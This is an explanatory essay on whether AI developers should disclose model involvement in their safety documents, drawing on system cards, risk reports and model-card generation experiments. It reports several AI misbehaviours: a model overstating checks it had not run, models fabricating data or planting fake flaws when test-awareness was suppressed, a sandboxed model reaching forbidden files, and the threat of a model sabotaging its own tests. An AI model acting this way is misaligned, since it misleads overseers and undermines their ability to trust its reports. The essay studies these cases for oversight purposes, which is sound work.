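# Should AI developers disclose AI authorship of their own safety documentation?

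## Safety documents and the ways a model can help to write them

In safety documentation, an AI developer reports a model's risks, tests and safeguards, or argues about them to a government. Customers, regulators and outside researchers use it to judge whether a model is safe, usually without access to the underlying evidence. Developers now use AI models to help produce these documents, and the model they use can be the one whose safety is in question or a closely related one. Whether the developer should disclose this depends a good deal on the kind of document and what the model did.

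### The documents and their readers

The oldest of these documents is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach to each released model a one- or two-page record of what the model is and is not for, how they tested it and on what data, how well it did for different groups of people, and what caveats apply. The name of the person or organisation that built the model appears near the top, which lets readers infer possible conflicts of interest.

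A system card is the much longer report that a developer now publishes with a major model, giving its test results, known risks and safeguards. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, distinguishes it from a model card by scope. A model card describes a trained model and its proper use, while a system card also covers the filters and usage rules around the model and the reasoning behind the decision to release it. Developers don't use these names consistently. Google DeepMind puts much of what others put in a system card under the title "model card". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a list of corrections in which one entry changes "model card" to "system card" and a later entry refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card".

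According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a risk report presents an argument about how much risk all of a developer's models pose together, given the safeguards in place, and each system card covers one new model and how it changes that argument. Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a chain of numbered claims about misalignment, meaning models acting in ways their developer did not intend. Claim 1 is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Claim 3, that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed, rests on four sub-claims.

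Red-team reports record what happened when people attacked a model to make it fail. Many appear only as a chapter or summary inside a system card. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of such attacks by over 400 outside experts, and The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) praises the figure as the sort of claim that could embarrass the company if false. Policy submissions are documents a developer sends to a government, for instance in response to a consultation on a new rule. They tend to contain few measurements and a lot of argument, so the wording is most of what officials receive.

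The developer writes all of these documents and usually runs the tests too. Outsiders also contribute. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Anthropic printed an excerpt from METR's report verbatim. But Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The AI Downside notes that, in general, the maker writes the card, runs the evaluations and chooses the sections.

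Samadi's list of readers includes users who want to know a model's limits, policymakers, safety researchers, journalists, and business customers who want assurance. There is some evidence that these readers act on what they read. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, reports that the cards have a moderate effect on how often people download the models. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports Fable 5's precautions "according to a lengthy system card". Regulators also belong on the list, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 refers to a compliance framework that the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules.

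Readers of safety documents depend on the wording, because the same result can sound mild or alarming depending on who describes it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concludes that Anthropic reported some safety regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. One was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. This appears to be a test in which the testers wrote the opening steps of the sabotage themselves and measured how often the model carried on. Anthropic describes it that way deep in the card, judges the behaviour not actively dangerous, and leaves it out of the executive summary. Simula says the model "actively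 works against" attempts to test it, which is a stronger claim than that set-up supports.

The documents have also grown far beyond a page or two. The card for Claude 4, in May 2025, ran to 120 pages, nearly three times the length of its predecessor by the blogger Simon Willison's estimate. The Fable 5 card of 9 June 2026 runs to 319 pages. Anthropic published another card on 30 June, followed by the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within a week around the start of September. They add that developers often test different things, or the same thing under different settings, which makes their evidence hard to compare.

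Even devoted readers skip parts of system cards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, has a section headed "Another Week Another Giant System Card" and glosses over whatever had changed little since the previous three cards. Its sequel, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, concentrates on the changes from the start. OpenAI sometimes avoids the repetition. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, referred readers to earlier cards for most of the safety measures. The cards also take a long time to write. The alignment chapter of the Fable 5 card alone took over a hundred hours of expert time, which helps explain why a developer would want a model's help.

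### Six roles for a model

The lightest role is editing, where the model corrects or smooths text a person wrote. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic changed the card's British spellings to American ones, which is the sort of job anyone might give to a model.

When a model drafts a document, it writes the text from notes or results. The Fable 5 card describes a case from ordinary engineering work. An Anthropic employee was looking for bugs in a new feature for storing credentials, and Claude was helping to write up the findings. Claude opened a test session to see whether credentials with the same name could collide, did nothing else in that session, and then reported the collision as a fact. When the employee asked whether there was any proof, Claude checked the session and found it empty.

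Analysing results means turning raw output into a finding. To learn how Mythos 5 behaved during training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and some of the underlying transcripts.

Grading is narrower. The model marks individual answers against a standard, and the marks add up to a score. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness has 1,350 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair are for the same thing, but from opposite political sides. On its Transparency Hub, a site of plain-language summaries, Anthropic (2026) explains, "Another Claude model then grades the answers."

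A model can also build or repair the tests. An Anthropic engineer had a near-final version of Mythos 5 run a script that translated a bank of safety-test prompts into six languages. When the work stopped, the model traced the problem to a dead access key. It then presented its code as "verified by tonight's run", although the code had changed since that run. The engineer had to push the model to run the final version from end to end.

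Finally, a model can review a draft. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, a near-final draft of the Fable 5 card's alignment chapter and access to many of the internal Slack channels where staff had discussed the work. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important, and printed the reply in the card.

Editing and drafting affect a document's wording, while analysing, grading and building tests affect its findings. If a model drafts a misleading sentence about a correct table, a careful reader can catch the error by checking the table. If a model grades too leniently, the table itself is wrong, and even an author who writes every word will report the wrong number in good faith. A rule that required disclosure only of who wrote the text would not cover the model's grading.

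The two groups overlap. Claude's report on the credentials was drafting, but it also recorded a finding that no test had produced. A light edit can also change the substance of a document. Someone who shortens "our monitoring found no sabotage" to "the model does not sabotage" has made a claim that no monitoring could support. Mythos Preview's review praised the Fable 5 chapter for tying each statement about what testing did not find to the method used. Reviewing doesn't fit neatly into either group, because a reviewer's comments may change a phrase or lead staff to re-examine the data, and a published review also gives readers a reason to trust the rest of the document.

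### Which model does the work

The helper may be the assessed model, the one whose safety the document describes. The objection is that the traits in doubt could affect what the model writes about itself. Both lapses above, the empty test session and the premature "verified", came from a near-final version of the model that the Fable 5 card assesses. A model that habitually overstates what it has checked could do the same when describing its own tests.

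A related model from the same developer has no such direct stake, but it likely shares training data, methods and errors with the assessed model. Its check therefore misses mistakes that both models tend to make, which statisticians call correlated errors. Another problem is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate text more favourably when it or a related model wrote the text, or is said to have written it. Anthropic's cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both include tests for this kind of bias.

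Another developer's model should share fewer of these faults, but probably still some, since large models learn from much of the same public text. However, few companies would let a competitor's model read their internal discussions. Mythos Preview could compare the draft with such discussions because it was Anthropic's own model.

These cases are easy to confuse. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and differ only in their safeguards, so if either writes about the other, the model is in effect writing about itself. In its review of a chapter about Mythos 5, Mythos Preview wrote of "my alignment properties", and Anthropic added a note correcting the error. The day after Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that it had credited to that model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. If the developer's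 staff and its models can confuse one Claude model with another, a statement that "Claude" helped, without specifying the model, is of little use to an outsider.

### Writing a document and answering for it

A model can write a document but cannot be answerable for its accuracy, because nobody can fine the model, dismiss it or summon it before a committee if the document is wrong. When the employee challenged the report on the credentials, Claude gave a frank explanation and even said that the word "indeterminate" had been "doing dishonest work". That explanation was useful, but it is all a model can offer.

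A named person or body must therefore sign off on the document and accept responsibility for it. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model bears on the latest risk report. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that a model card's accuracy depends on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", as quoted in The AI Downside.

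A developer has a duty to correct errors in its safety documents, whether a person or a model made them. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a speed-up of 16.53 times on one test, although the company's own analysis had given 22.33. The Fable 5 card later acknowledged and corrected the error. The wrong figure was the one for Claude Opus 4.5, so presumably a person or a model copied the wrong line.

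### Three forms of the question

Readers have begun to raise the question of AI authorship. *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* examines a document that Anthropic published under a California law, AB 2013, and identifies formatting that Claude often produces, such as dark blue headings with subtitles in light grey italics. It grants that style alone proves nothing, and then uses an AI detector.

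Anthropic could have settled the point in a sentence. The first question is whether a developer should disclose a model's help at all. If so, the second is which roles to disclose, because a company might reasonably mention its model graders but not a model's help with spelling. The third is how much detail to give. A disclosure statement, the published account of which model did what and what people checked, can be as brief as "we used AI tools". Anthropic gave much more detail about its model reviewer, including the model's name, the full main prompt, what the model had access to, and its reply.

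One position is that developers need not disclose any AI use, because a company is responsible for its documents however it produced them, and a label may only make readers distrust accurate text. The opposite position is that developers should disclose every use, because readers cannot allow for a role they do not know about. An intermediate position is that developers should disclose the roles that shape findings, along with any drafting or review in which an unnoticed error could change a reader's judgement of the risk. A stricter view is that developers should keep the assessed model out of some roles altogether, because disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it.

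## What developers have disclosed so far

Anthropic has described its models repairing tests, sorting transcripts, grading answers and reviewing drafts of its safety documents. Some of these descriptions include the full prompt and the model's reply, while others contain little more than the words "another AI model".

### The model that repaired its own tests

The Claude Opus 4.6 card of February 2026 contains a short passage titled "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic says there that its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. They did this through Claude Code, a tool that lets the model read, write and run code. Anthropic calls this a structural challenge because the evaluation process increasingly relies on the models themselves.

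Software of this kind sets the model's tasks, gives it tools, records what it does and scores the results. Small changes to the software can alter a published score. After releasing the card, Anthropic improved the program that detects cheating, and the new version flagged three more cases on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. This lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, the program flagged 11 answers from a multi-agent set-up. Anthropic removed the leaked solutions and reran those questions. Eight answers were still right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The corrections are tiny, and Anthropic doesn't say that Opus 4.6 had worked on the cheating detector, but they show that scores depend partly on code that outside readers never see.

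Anthropic says that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. For example, such a model might "repair" a tool so that it failed only on tasks where a high score would have delayed the release. A model's unintentional mistake can distort a score as easily as deliberate sabotage can, and Anthropic warns that hurried teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

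The company judged that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since some of the tests that found nothing may have run on software the model had worked on. But the evidence also included examinations of Opus 4.6 by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and reports from Anthropic staff on how the model behaved in their daily work.

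One part of the release decision depended heavily on staff judgment, which a bug in the test software would not have changed. Anthropic had set scores in advance below which it could easily rule out the next level of risk from automated AI research. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores, so the company relied on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher.

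In the passage, Anthropic does not say which tests Opus 4.6 worked on, how many changes it made or whether a person read them all. It says it is developing mitigations but names none. A reader who wants to discount the affected results can't tell which ones they are, and someone who reads only the card's abstract would not learn that the issue exists.

### Sorting and grading

The August 2026 risk report describes a search for misuse that depended almost entirely on a model's reading. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. To find out whether anyone had sought help with a weapon, Anthropic had Claude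 Sonnet 5 read every user message. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-team exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

People therefore read 92 conversations from an archive too large for any team to read in full. If Sonnet 5 overlooked a dangerous one, nobody would have seen it, and The Next Web mentions no check on the conversations that the model did not flag. The disclosure is still useful because it names the model, gives the count at each stage and shows where people were involved, which lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on Sonnet 5.

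Anthropic is similarly exact about one measurement in the Fable 5.1 card, which is how often Mythos 5.1 reasoned during training about whatever would be grading its work. Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and answered yes or no. Anthropic instructed it to ignore cases where the task itself mentioned a grader, since a model would naturally notice one there. By this count, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about graders in most of the longer coding tasks at the start of training and in about 5% of alignment-related tasks at the end. Anthropic printed a randomly chosen positive example, which lets readers see what Opus 4.8 counted, but gave no figure there for how often people agreed with Opus 4.8's answers.

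Elsewhere the same card mentions only "extensive model-assisted review", alongside experts' reading of hundreds of transcripts. The summaries on the Transparency Hub can be just as vague. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports that "another AI model" reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattering users or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The new model improved on Claude Sonnet 5 in all but one. The summary refers readers to the full card for the method. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the reviewer was a Claude model, and so can't judge how likely it was to share the blind spots of the model it reviewed.

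Disclosing that a model graded the transcripts doesn't help readers much if the scale is unclear. In the Fable 5.2 card of November 2026, Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for awareness of being tested, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The forum writer cheema (2026) explains the scoring in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A 6 means that the awareness affected a concrete choice, while a score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence was weak or that the awareness had no connection to what the model did. cheema thinks the card's wording still leaves it unclear how common the awareness is, and that Anthropic says little about how it changes the model's behaviour.

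### How Claude reviews a draft

Since April 2026, Anthropic has also published its own models' reviews of its safety documents, usually under the heading "Claude's review of this assessment". The reviews appear in the cards for Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the contents page of a card that Anthropic published in May lists one too. Anthropic describes the practice as experimental and says it gives extra assurance that the company's account is accurate and complete.

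For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the alignment chapter to Claude Mythos 5. The model had access to many internal Slack channels, where staff had held the vast majority of their discussion of the assessment, and it could direct subagents, other AI agents that each handle part of a task. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with those discussions and judge whether the draft contained "any material misrepresentations", left out important concerns or fell short in another important way. Anthropic wanted a big-picture review and told the model not to look for typos.

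The prompt also set limits. Anthropic wanted to be as open as it could without revealing competitively sensitive information, drawing attention to ways of misusing the model or publishing claims that it could not back up. It told Mythos 5 that it would like to publish the model's opinion, and asked for a short summary that kept to the same limits. It also told Mythos 5 to avoid discussing earlier reviews, presumably so that the model would not simply repeat an old verdict.

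Mythos 5 called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary". It reported checking a sample of the figures against the underlying data, including a comparison that staff had corrected after finding a bug in a test. Its reservations were about what Anthropic had left out.

The most serious omission concerned how models behaved in outside testing. An external partner had put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model sent code that fetched files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic reported this in the card and rated it low in severity, partly because the models had not hidden what they did. But according to Mythos 5, staff had grouped the incident with two other observations of "resourceful-but-concerning behavior", which the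 card covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe those two, and that it considered neither as concerning as the one it had reported. Readers can't check that, and they know about the grouping only because of the review.

Mythos 5 also pointed out that the card's list of blind spots omitted some that staff had identified, such as too few test scenarios for certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that the main discussion had been about behaviours too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise well, which is an inherent limit of such testing rather than a temporary gap. The distinction is reasonable, but a permanent limit is, if anything, more important to disclose. The card does mention "relatively thin coverage" of scenarios with several agents and of very long tasks.

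The last omission was a borderline result on a sensitive kind of content. Anthropic said it left the result out because it was within noise, meaning small enough to be chance. Mythos 5 agreed, but added that changes to the product had since addressed the result. Anthropic didn't explain in its reply why a result within noise needed addressing, though the changes may have had another cause.

Anthropic asked the model whether the draft was a broadly accurate summary of the company's internal investigations, which is a narrower question than the heading suggests. It did not ask whether the investigations reached the truth. The blogger thezvi made the same observation about an earlier review in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. A faithful summary would pass even if everyone on the staff had overlooked the same problem. Anthropic also describes a single instance of Mythos 5 and does not say whether it ran the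 prompt more than once, so readers have to trust that it did not choose the most favorable of several replies.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, argues in a comment reprinted by thezvi that outsiders can more readily believe a company's report of what a model answered than the company's own verdict on a messy question where it has a stake. In response, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked what the reviewer would do if staff made the summary unreasonable to various degrees. The answer would affect how much such a review should reassure anyone.

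### "Milder" summaries in the Opus 4.7 card

The April review had found a different kind of problem. Anthropic published the Opus 4.7 card on 16 April 2026, nine days after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it had decided not to release generally. It used Mythos Preview as the reviewer. The blog post *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* quotes the prompt's central question. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 nearly the same question five months later.

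Mythos Preview found the alignment chapter a fair summary. It confirmed that the draft disclosed the three issues that had received the most attention inside the company, including a finding that Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when researchers suppressed its internal sense of being tested. But it noted that some summary bullets at the top of the chapter were "milder" than the detailed sections below or the wording researchers had used during the work.

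The parts of the review quoted in the blog post do not identify the bullets, but the post includes a likely example of the same softening. In the experiment that suppressed the model's sense of being tested, Opus 4.7 sometimes made up data or claimed to be human. Once, after failing to find real security flaws in some code, it inserted fake ones. In the detailed section, Anthropic called the results "moderately concerning" because they suggested that the model might be honest partly because it senses a test. The executive summary, as quoted in the post, mentions a slightly larger increase in deception than in earlier models and describes the effect as modest overall. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the detailed section includes the warning that the model's honesty in tests may be a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere.

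Mythos Preview also wrote that staff had put the assessment together "under real time pressure", would have liked more time to explain the results on awareness of being tested, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. It advised readers to weigh the overall conclusions accordingly. Anthropic said it broadly agreed with the review, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026).

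A patient reader could have noticed that the bullets at the top of the chapter were milder than the rest of it. The haste and the two extra observations that Mythos 5 mentioned in September came to light only because the reviewer had access to the company's internal discussions.

### The review in the August risk report

For section 2.20 of the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave the reviewing model more access and asked it a broader question. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 could consult internal documents and the company's codebase as well as Slack. In the 24-minute review, Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew, and whether the company had redacted too much. The model could therefore tell the public whether the redactions were excessive, which outside readers can't judge without the full text.

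The conflict of interest was more direct than in the system cards because Mythos 5 was now reviewing an argument about its own safety, as well as that of other models. It acknowledged this at the start of its review: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models."

It went on to call the text candid and largely faithful, but it had serious criticisms. It wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The mechanism Anthropic relied on to keep certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has trained on a test may do well on it without behaving any better elsewhere. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, links the review's concern to sub-claim 3.4.3, a step in Anthropic's argument that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed. Thezvi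 has doubts about the same step because a company that knows what it will measure is likely to end up managing the measurement.

Mythos 5 also objected that Anthropic had blacked out the whole account of an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

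Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported "very low". In the review, Mythos 5 also disclosed that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. That may be the review's most useful sentence for judging how firm the rating is.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address two of them in more detail, but it published the report anyway. The review therefore served as a critical note attached to a nearly finished text and did little to change it. Mythos 5 found the weak points in less than half an hour, but fixing them would have taken staff much longer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers at Anthropic, can request an external review of a risk report, but thezvi notes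 that it had not done so.

### Who writes the prose, and what other developers say

None of these disclosures says that a model drafted the text of a safety document. In the passages of the Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1 cards discussed above, Anthropic mentions debugging, analysis, rating and review, but not drafting. The Next Web's article on the risk report and *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* don't mention drafting either. The exception is the reviews themselves, which are written by a model and attributed to it by name.

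Readers cannot tell from this silence whether models drafted the rest. A list of human authors would not settle the question. Anthropic's pilot risk report of October 2025 names four authors and two internal reviewers (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Readers therefore know whom to hold responsible, but any of the six could have used a model to write a paragraph or the whole first draft. The subject experts who, according to Anthropic, write up their own findings could have done the same.

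OpenAI has made at least one comparable disclosure about testing, saying that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped diagnose evaluations during its own development. As with Opus 4.6, the model was working on the tests used to assess it. "Diagnose" could mean explaining why a test crashed, which a person can easily confirm, or concluding that a worrying score was due to a fault in the test, which could remove the score from the record.

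The table below contains only Anthropic's documents and this one statement by OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese developers may also have made disclosures. Anthropic's long list does not show that it relies on models more than its competitors do, since a company that publishes hundreds of pages about its testing has more occasions to mention using them. The table also omits policy submissions, where it matters most whether a model drafted the text, because officials have little besides the wording to go on.

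| Developer | Document | Role disclosed | Model used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 card, February 2026 | Debugging test software, analysing results, fixing problems | Claude Opus 4.6, the assessed model |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 card, April 2026 | Reviewing the alignment chapter | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 card, June 2026 | Summarising and rating training transcripts | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |
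| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 card, June 2026 | Reviewing the alignment chapter | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Risk report, August 2026 | Screening contractors' conversations | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Anthropic | Risk report, August 2026 | Reviewing the draft and its redactions | Claude Mythos 5, one of the assessed models |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 card, September 2026 | Rating training transcripts | Claude Opus 4.8 |
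| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 card, September 2026 | Reviewing the alignment chapter | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic | Transparency Hub summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Grading about 4,100 test sessions | "Another AI model" |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 card, November 2026 | Scoring transcripts for awareness of being tested | A judge model |
| OpenAI | Statement about GPT-5.3-Codex | Helping to diagnose evaluations | GPT-5.3-Codex, the assessed model |

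## What AI drafting saves and what errors it brings

Developers have good reasons to consider letting models draft their safety documents, if they don't already. Anthropic now publishes long system cards every few weeks. A model can turn a table of results into paragraphs within seconds, which would leave experts more time for testing.

A model could also help keep a long document consistent. The same result may appear in a summary, a chapter and a chart, and people lose track. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card twice in June. Three sections had charts labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and another gave the wrong effort setting for the model's best result on a test. A model that compared every mention of a result with its source might have caught these errors before publication.

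Many smaller developers publish little or no documentation. Hugging Face and similar sites for sharing AI work host more than two million models and datasets, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, and many of the contributors lack the capacity to document them well. Even popular models often have short model cards. Of the thousand most popular models on Hugging Face, 926 had a card in English, and only 231 of those cards contained at least 1,000 words of description, according to Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*.

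### Experiments on automatic model cards

Toma and colleagues tested two tools on 48 of the longer cards. The first, MCTIDY, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to rearrange an existing card to fit a standard template. The researchers instructed the model to keep everything and add nothing. To check the result, they broke each original card into a list of separate facts, typically 69, and checked the new card for each one.

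The median card kept 93.8% of the facts, and the worst kept 47.9%. Although the task was only to move text around, the model added or misread something in 147 of 1,440 sections, most often in those on intended users and ethical considerations. In ten cards, it copied the template's description of an ethics section as if it were content. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that the original did not document.

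With the second tool, MCGENIE, a model writes the card from scratch. The researchers removed the existing cards and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the other files for each model, including its configuration and any research paper. Gemini had to cite a file for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where the files did not cover a section. By the researchers' count, 26 of the 48 cards (54%) were entirely correct. The others had one to three faulty sections.

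That count came from a jury of AI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each section with the files, and GPT-5 resolved their disagreements, so Gemini was evaluating its own output. When the files were too large, the models received only those that the card cited and could not detect contradictions in the rest. The researchers studied the errors that the jury reported but did not check by hand that they were real.

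In about 60% of the reported errors, the card did not match its cited source, for instance on the size of a dataset. Another 23% were guesses, such as inferring from a model's name that it specialised in a language. Some errors came from the sources themselves. For OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3, the paper describes audio input with 80 channels, but the configuration file specifies 128. Gemini gave the paper's figure and cited the paper correctly, so a reader who checked the citation would have found nothing wrong.

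The jury's count says little about what the cards left out. Toma and colleagues also counted how many of the 48 cards had nothing in a given section:

| Section of the card | Empty in the original cards | Empty in MCGENIE's cards |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation of training data | 20 | 7 |
| Uses the model is not meant for | 19 | 16 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Measures of performance | 7 | 15 |
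| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |

Gemini found technical details that the original authors had omitted, but it left the caveats section blank four times as often as they did. This was partly because a model restricted to the files should not invent caveats that they lack. The original authors presumably knew many of the limits from having built the model. A card without caveats could still count as entirely correct, because an empty section contains no false statements.

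MetaGAI, published in April 2026, is a larger test. Zhang and colleagues assembled 2,541 sets, each containing a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. Several models combined each set into a reference card, and people rated a sample of 100. Ten models then wrote the card from the paper alone.

The best of the ten, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.55 out of 5 for the quality of its model cards but omitted 21% of the fields filled in the reference cards. Access to the repository and the web page barely helped, which suggests that the model had overlooked information rather than lacked it. Its quality score may be too high, because the same model had selected the evidence for the reference cards and a larger Qwen model was one of the three judges.

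Quality and coverage diverged more for OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, which scored 4.28 for quality but filled only about 22% of the fields. On average, the ten models covered more than 70% of explicit fields, such as a model's basic details, but less than half of abstract ones, such as ethical considerations. Zhang and colleagues advise treating the cards as "structured preliminary drafts" that people must still review.

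Both experiments test whether a model can find and restate facts that someone has already recorded. The hardest sentences in a system card are judgments about risk, which can't be looked up in a file. A model could have fluently written up Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but that conclusion rested on staff judgment, and no checklist would have shown whether the evidence justified it. Similarity scores don't help much either. MCGENIE's cards averaged about 0.9 in similarity to the originals, where 1 means nearly identical, but Toma and colleagues point out that a text can closely resemble its source and still contain invented details.

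The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably copy figures more reliably. It's less clear that they would be better at identifying which caveat a reader needs, particularly if nobody has written it down.

The experiments also provide little information about working time. For MCTIDY, Toma and colleagues measured how much text they changed. Removing the unsupported additions altered only about 1% of the median card, which they take as a sign that light supervision is enough. But to find that 1%, they had to compare the whole card with a checklist that two of them had corrected over three rounds. A developer that budgeted only for making the corrections would badly underestimate the work.

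### Savings in regulated writing

Drug companies have a similar problem with clinical study reports, which present a trial's results to regulators and can run to 300 pages. Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* describes how Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic, built a system around Claude to write them. Its staff writers had averaged 2.3 reports a year. The system combines material from the company's records with wording that experts have already approved, and people then review the draft.

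The headline claim is that the time needed to produce the documentation fell from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. On the same page, a Novo Nordisk director says Claude cut writing time by 90%, which would reduce ten weeks to one. Presumably the ten minutes covers only the software's run, while the 90% includes some human work. *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*, published by MongoDB, which supplies the system's database, gives the baseline as twelve weeks.

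These claims come from a customer and two of its suppliers. Anthropic does not say how many reports the figures cover or how the work was timed, and it gives no error rate. It does report that review cycles have halved and that regulators have responded well. If so, the drafts are at least usable, but reviewers may also finish sooner because they check fluent text less closely.

Even if the savings are real, an AI developer should expect smaller ones. A clinical study report has a fairly standard structure, and the trial's plan sets out most of the analyses beforehand. System cards change with each release as staff add tests and find unexpected behaviour. Wording approved for the last model would therefore cover less of the next card, and the new parts often matter most for safety.

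### Anthropic's citation in the Concord case

Some of the best-documented drafting errors began with tasks that most people would consider clerical. One occurred in a copyright case that Concord and other music publishers brought against Anthropic. In April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Anthropic submitted a declaration by Olivia Chen, one of its data scientists, about the margin of error to use in a sample. A footnote cited an article in *The American Statistician* in support.

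The footnote cited a real article but gave the wrong title and authors. One of Anthropic's outside lawyers explained the error under oath in Dukanovic (2025), *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. A colleague had found the article through Google, and Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. It also introduced wording errors into two other citations.

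The lawyers checked the footnote by opening the link, confirming that the article supported Chen's point, and correcting the volume and page numbers, but they didn't notice that the title and authors were wrong. Their check wasn't designed to catch that kind of mistake, because a person who copies a citation from the page in front of them rarely invents its authors.

Dukanovic called the footnote "an honest citation mistake" and stressed that Chen had relied on a real article. The publishers, in Concord Music (2025), described it as a citation to a non-existent article and said that Claude had generated false information about at least three sources. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025), the magistrate judge struck the paragraph containing the citation, said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, and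 questioned how it could have survived a manual check. The error damaged the rest of the document even though Claude had done no analysis for the footnote and the argument the footnote supported was sound.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

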